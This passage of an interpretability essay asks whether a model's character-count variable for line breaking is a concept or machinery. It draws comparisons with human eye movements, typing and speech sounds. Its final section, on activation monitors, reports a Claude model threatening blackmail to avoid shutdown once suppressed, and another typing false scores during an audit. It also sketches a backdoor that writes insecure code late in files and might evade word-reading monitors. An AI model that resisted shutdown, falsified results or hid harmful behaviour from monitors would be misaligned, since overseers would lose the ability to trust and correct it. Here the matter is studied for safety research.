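The typing result resembles one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers swapped the number words inside the model, it reported a different line length but still broke the line in the same place. In both cases, a report and a skilled action can draw on different information about the same thing. The typing result is stronger evidence of two separate processes, because the typists' speed showed that the inner loop had detected the real mistakes.

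Typing also involves a kind of position tracking. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) notes that a typist who goes back to fix a letter has to resume at the right point, and it puts error rates at roughly 10–15% in typing, compared with under 1% in speech. It also says expert typists type much better than their explicit knowledge of the keyboard would suggest. Many can hit a key instantly but would struggle to name the keys next to it.

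A beginning typist looking for the R key thinks about where it is. After years of practice, she can press it while thinking about the sentence she is typing. Practice can therefore change whether information about the same subject is part of a thought or part of the underlying machinery. But this doesn't show that a single representation changes roles, because practice may build a new representation that guides the fingers while the old one fades.

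### The position of a sound in a word

The words "gum" and "mug" contain the same three sounds, so a listener's brain has to register the order of the sounds to tell the words apart. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for a record of this order in the brains of epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The 20 patients listened to 152 short sentences. The analysis used 59 electrodes from nine of them, located over a part of the auditory cortex that responds to speech.

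The researchers treated the activity at these electrodes as a list of numbers and measured how the list changed from each speech sound to the next within a word. The changes got smaller as the word went on, with a correlation of −0.38 between size and position. Their direction differed between consonants and vowels. So the brain's response carries information about both where a sound comes in a word and what kind of sound it is.

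Predictability could have produced the same pattern, since later sounds in a word are usually easier to predict and predictable sounds cause weaker responses. The researchers therefore divided the sounds into four groups by predictability. Responses still declined with position in every group, except that they rose at the fourth position for the least predictable sounds.

This result, like a successful probe in a language model, doesn't show that the brain uses the information. Momeni and colleagues could intervene only in an artificial network trained to repeat words. They changed one sound at a chosen position by editing the network's internal state, using a formula in which the position sets both the size and the direction of the edit. The network then produced exactly the intended word 93% of the time when that word was real and 72% when it was invented.

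A second 2026 study found a positional code for planned speech. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* describes recordings from two people in a trial of speech implants as they tried to say sequences of sounds. Before they began, their neural activity encoded the sounds at several positions in the coming word by combining representations of the individual sounds. When they were preparing more than one word, the activity mostly encoded only the first.

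These codes are relevant to the test of free recombination, because if the brain can put the same representation of a sound into different positions, it has something like the fillers and roles that McCoy and colleagues found in artificial networks. But that doesn't give a listener the thought that "mug" ends in a *g*. In 1979, José Morais and colleagues found that Portuguese adults who had never learned to read couldn't add a sound to the start of a made-up word or remove the first one, though they understood speech well. Adults from similar backgrounds who had learned to read late in life could. So a person's speech system can recombine sounds and positions that the person can't reason about. Likewise, a model's ability to use its count in several line-breaking situations isn't enough to make the count a concept in the strict sense.

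### How far the comparison goes

Like these human processes, the character count is fast, comes from long training or practice, and mostly serves a narrow purpose. A reader prepares most saccades within a single fixation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku computes most of its count in its first two layers. People say almost nothing about their saccades or keystrokes while they read or type, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no number words active while it was only wrapping a passage.

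People and models seem to differ when questioned, but the questions weren't equivalent. People had to recognise their own eye movements (saccades) and were nearly at chance. Sonnet 4.5 only had to describe the text, and it gave the length of a line correctly on nearly every trial. A person can also estimate the length of a line easily by looking at it. A closer match for the people's task is asking a model how it adds, which Claude 3.5 Haiku explained incorrectly.

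People judge the length of a line using a concept they learned separately from eye control, for example by comparing sticks or using a ruler. The concept and the eye control can exist without each other. Someone blind from birth can know that a line of braille has 40 cells without ever having made a return sweep, and a newborn makes saccades without any concept of a line. Nobody has shown such a separation in a language model, which learned both its counter and its knowledge about line lengths by training on text. The "@@" illusion suggests that a model uses the same counter to judge length and to break lines.

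Eye control also relies on imprecise muscles, so about two thirds of return sweeps need a correction, but the text stays the same wherever the eyes land. A model computes its count from the text and uses it to choose the next token. If a wrong count leads it to misplace a line break, that break becomes part of the text it reads next.

A closer human counterpart is writing on a typewriter. A bell rang a few characters before the right margin, and the typist had to decide whether the next word would fit and, if not, whether to hyphenate it or start a new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem in the aluminum example. A practised typist might solve it by habit, but she could also think "six characters left, and the word has eight". The comparison with eye movements makes the machinery view look more natural partly because people rarely think about their eye movements but sometimes think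 about where to end a line.

Even a close resemblance between a network's bookkeeping and human eye-movement control would support the machinery view only if there were independent reasons to regard eye-movement control as machinery. It isn't enough that steering one's eyes doesn't feel like thinking, since the dispute is about whether states of this kind can be concepts. Saying that eye control belongs to the muscles wouldn't help either, because that reason wouldn't apply to a language model.

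A better reason is that the brain uses information about eye movements that people apparently can't report. Clarke and colleagues point out that people searching a picture are slower to look back at places they have checked, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes have been. Yet people are poor at saying where they looked. This is some evidence that the record is cut off from general reasoning, as a subpersonal state would be on Stich's account. The evidence is incomplete because a person might use the record in a judgement without being able to report it, and researchers can't swap the record in someone's brain to see which judgements change.

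If eye control counts as machinery because it is isolated from reasoning, then a language model's character count is machinery only if it is also isolated from reasoning. This condition applies whatever turns out to be true of human eyes.

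## What the answer implies for the claim that models think in human terms

When people say that language models think in human terms, they may mean that a model reports and reasons with the concepts people have (the *contents claim*), that every variable inside it is a human concept (the *inventory claim*), or that it works things out by the steps people use (the *procedure claim*). One of these claims can be true while another is false. A machine that does long division, for example, follows a human procedure without having any concepts. Whether the character count is a concept matters a great deal for the inventory claim but little for the other two.

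### Who makes which claim

Anthropic's July 2026 summary of the J-space research comes closest to making the contents claim. It describes Claude's workspace as consisting almost entirely of words. When Claude reads code with a bug nobody has pointed out, "ERROR" appears in the J-space, and when it reads the letters of a protein sequence, the protein's function appears. These are human concepts, and Claude reasons with them. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has and replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

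The method may make the workspace look more verbal than it is. The lens has one pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can find only words. If Claude also reasons with something nobody has a word for, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing. Anthropic suspects that the workspace is verbal because Claude can act only by producing words, whereas people also think in images, sounds and planned movements. That may be right, but the lens can't confirm it because it would miss any nonverbal content.

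Anthropic also writes that Claude's internals have organised themselves in a way "reminiscent of our own minds". This comparison concerns the division between a small reportable part and a large automatic remainder. A creature with entirely unfamiliar concepts could have the same division, so the comparison does not establish the inventory claim. Anthropic mentions differences that count against the procedure claim. In the brain, signals cycle through the same circuits, while Claude's workspace develops over a single pass through the layers. Human working memory fades within seconds, but Claude can look up anything it stored earlier in the text.

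Anthropic's wording isn't always this careful. When it introduces the tool that turns activations into text, it says that these lists of numbers encode Claude's thoughts. Taken literally, that would make the character count part of a thought.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject even the contents claim. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared, such as sentiment. Their best examples come from games. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people still don't understand the general idea behind it. Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero learned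 chess by playing against itself, while a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so its concepts are probably closer to ours.

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for machine concepts, partly to remind researchers that a machine's concept of "sentiment" may differ from their own. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma score its own answers and trained a new vocabulary entry on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this new sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person trying to give a bad recipe would just get the quantities wrong, so the new word doesn't mean quite the same thing as "good".

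The same caution applies to bookkeeping variables. "Characters since the last line break" only roughly describes such a variable, because the model's count can be off by several characters and a stray "@@" can disrupt it.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to teach Gemma a word about length. When they asked it for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, it never complied on the test instructions. They then replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word and trained only that word's vector, using examples of answers with the right and wrong lengths. Many more answers then had the right length, so Gemma could already write them before the training. The new word may only have meant "write much more than usual", so the result doesn't establish that Gemma lacks the human concept of length. Ordinary requests about length also work in some cases, since asking Llama for a ten-word sentence sets its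 countdown heads.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that features work like concepts because they bring together many appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, under different descriptions and in pictures. By that standard the character count qualifies too, since the model represents it in much the same way in verse and legal text. But Beckmann and Queloz reject the inventory claim. Training rewards any distinction that improves predictions, whether or not people draw it, so they don't expect every feature to match a human concept.

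The evidence also counts against the claim that models solve problems by human procedures, because they tend to use many partial methods at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway in Claude responds to "plays" and "sport" by promoting sports in general, while another responds to the name by promoting basketball and suppressing other sports. A network trained on the board game Othello seems to use many local rules, such as one that applies only when a piece has just landed on a particular square. It also has "clock features", which track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common near the end. These features are bookkeeping variables, although human players also know when a game is nearly over.

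Beckmann and Queloz attribute the difference to memory. People can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, so they look for one simple principle, but a model doesn't need one. This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, where people deliberately follow a method, but less so for perception. People judge depth from overlap, shading, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images, without having to hold these cues in working memory. Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting heads also pool several rough estimates, so they resemble a person judging a distance more than a person counting letters.

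Few researchers seem to hold the procedure claim. The clearest statement of it may be Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1.

The inventory claim has few outright defenders either, but some views are easy to confuse with it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed otherwise. This conjecture doesn't imply the inventory claim, because people can come to understand something they had no concept of before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans.

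The natural abstraction hypothesis comes closer to the claim that models think in human terms. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes it as the view that language models, and thinking systems in general, converge on concepts similar to ours. The paper contrasts this with a warning by Bereska and Gavves that features might become harder to interpret as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that scale will bring convergence, and expect the gap between machine concepts and ours to widen once machines can do things that people can't. Even if the hypothesis is right, it is about a model's concepts and doesn't establish how many of the model's variables are concepts.

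### What each verdict would change

If the character count is a concept in the strict sense, the model reasons with a running tally of characters as well as with numbers such as forty-six. That would slightly weaken the contents claim, because people have a concept of line length but hardly ever think with such a tally. If the count is machinery, the contents claim depends on the number the model builds from it, which is an ordinary human concept. The line-length experiments favour the second description, so the contents claim largely holds.

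The inventory claim is harder to defend. If counters are concepts, words like "character", "line" and "indent", which typesetters and programmers use every day, give it some support, but the quantities inside the model don't match those words exactly. For example, the "nesting depth" that Gao and colleagues found is closer to a density of opening brackets. Anyone can understand such a density, but programmers don't think about nesting that way.

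Almost any variable would count as a human concept if, as a defender could argue, people only had to understand its description. Even the number of the expert that handled a word would count, since one can always make the description longer. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any machine concept, but argue that people need short words because they can combine them, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". On their view, people can describe a quantity without having a concept of it.

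If counters are machinery, the inventory claim is false as stated, because some of the model's variables aren't concepts. Its defender can instead make the more sensible claim that every *concept* in the model is one that people have. The character count isn't a counterexample to that claim, because people also have states that track distances without being concepts, such as the ones that steer their eyes, and nobody takes these as evidence that people don't think in human terms.

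For the claim that models use human procedures, whether the count is a concept mainly affects which human process to compare the model with. The right comparison is eye control if the count is machinery, and a typist working out whether the next word will fit before the margin if it is a concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same as the typist in outline, but the details are quite different, since she doesn't get her answer by rotating one curve against another. Whether the model uses a human procedure therefore depends more on how detailed the description of the procedure is than on whether the count is a concept.

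### Keeping the claim testable

The fallback claim that every concept in the model is one that people have is reasonable only if something could show it to be false. Suppose researchers found a state that tracked a property nobody had ever thought of, and the model used this state to compare things, answer questions and make plans. A defender might reply that the state must be machinery rather than a concept, because people have no such concept. If that reply is always allowed, no discovery could count against the claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of neural networks to be falsifiable, and claims about a model's concepts should meet the same standard.

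The test for concepts therefore must not depend on likeness to human concepts. The tests of free recombination and of isolation from reasoning meet this requirement, so researchers can use them to decide whether a state is a concept before asking whether people have the same one. If a state passed and nobody had that concept, it would be a counterexample to the claim that models think in human terms.

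Membership in the J-space would be a poor test for the same reason. Its patterns correspond to tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. If being a concept meant being in the J-space, nearly every concept would have a human name by definition, and the finding that models think in human concepts would be uninformative. Tools that label features in English raise a similar problem, because their labels can use only words people already have. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers also want to find human-like concepts in networks, which makes such labels more tempting to accept.

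AlphaZero's chess concepts are promising candidates for a counterexample, at least outside language models. Schut and colleagues showed that grandmasters could learn them, but not that AlphaZero could combine them freely with other concepts. The phrase "concepts that people have" is also ambiguous. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so AlphaZero's concepts became human when the grandmasters learned them. Defenders of the claim should restrict it to concepts that people had before studying the model, because otherwise studying the model could make the claim true.

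### How much of a model people can describe

Estimates of how much of a model people can describe vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's largest feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, had about 34 million entries for a single layer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that Anthropic thought this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, though nobody has said precisely what a complete set would be.

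The plain-language descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recover 60–80% of the variance at the layer they describe. But their tool had already reached 30–40% before its main training, when it had learned only from summaries of the text. Roughly half of the final score may therefore come from saying what the text is about, which needn't reveal what the model is doing with it.

The most optimistic figures concern neurons, the individual units in the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives much higher figures in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides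 of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested descriptions of this kind on a related model. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a roughly correct description will rule out most random passages. A harder test removed the neuron and replaced its activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

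In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama promotes the name "John" both when the prompt describes John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the prompt is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

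A neuron that people can describe doesn't necessarily stand for a human concept. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and later detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". People can follow that history even though they have no concept that covers all three. If most neurons are like this, the figures are much stronger evidence for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand what networks learn than for the inventory claim.

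The figures are also weak evidence about bookkeeping. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position on a curve that ten features jointly cover. A list of neurons might include a dozen that respond near the end of a line and still not show that the model is counting. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. That average could easily hide damage to a narrow skill. For example, removing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly affected its predictions except at line breaks.

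Larger models may also require more description. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when all were allowed the same 2.9% loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore have to cover about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

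### What a monitor that reads words would miss

Safety researchers want to know what a model is thinking because its written reasoning may not show them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore sees an urgent need for monitors that read a model's activations.

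*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team had made by the end of 2025. If large laboratories no longer try to describe everything inside a model, their monitors will have to work on models that nobody fully understands.

Monitors that look for words can catch a lot. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything, and it didn't threaten blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such words, it sometimes made the threat. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model typed false scores into a file. The contents claim explains why looking for words works in such cases, since people have words for fakery and manipulation and the model seems to have been reasoning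 with the same concepts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the lens that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But its output is still tokens.

Such a monitor can miss the kind of variable used in line-breaking, since the lens showed no number words while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a wrapped passage. Line-breaking is harmless, but a harmful habit could depend on the same kind of variable. For example, training might leave a model with a tendency to write insecure code only near the end of long files, triggered by a position counter that the lens never shows as a word. The lens might still show "vulnerability" while the model wrote the code, but it might show nothing if the habit were as automatic as line-breaking.

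Elaborate schemes are probably easier to catch than simple, well-practised behaviours, which are the greater danger. Without its J-space, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely lost the ability to answer questions that need an unstated intermediate step, so a plan with several hidden steps would probably involve words that the lens could detect. Calling the variable behind a simple behaviour machinery rather than a concept wouldn't make the behaviour any safer, because a state can control what a model does even when it is cut off from the model's reasoning.

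Monitors don't have to rely on words, however. A simple probe can read the character count from a model's activations, though someone has to think to look for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared several ways of detecting harmful text. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they contribute to the output generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier needs examples of the harm but no name for the internal state that indicates it, so in principle it could use a counter as easily as a concept. It may miss kinds of harm that the examples don't include.

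Researchers could measure how much a word-reading monitor misses by training a model to insert a bug only after the 200th line of a file. They could then check whether the lens shows any sign of the bug as that line approaches, and whether a classifier trained on the model's activations detects it better.
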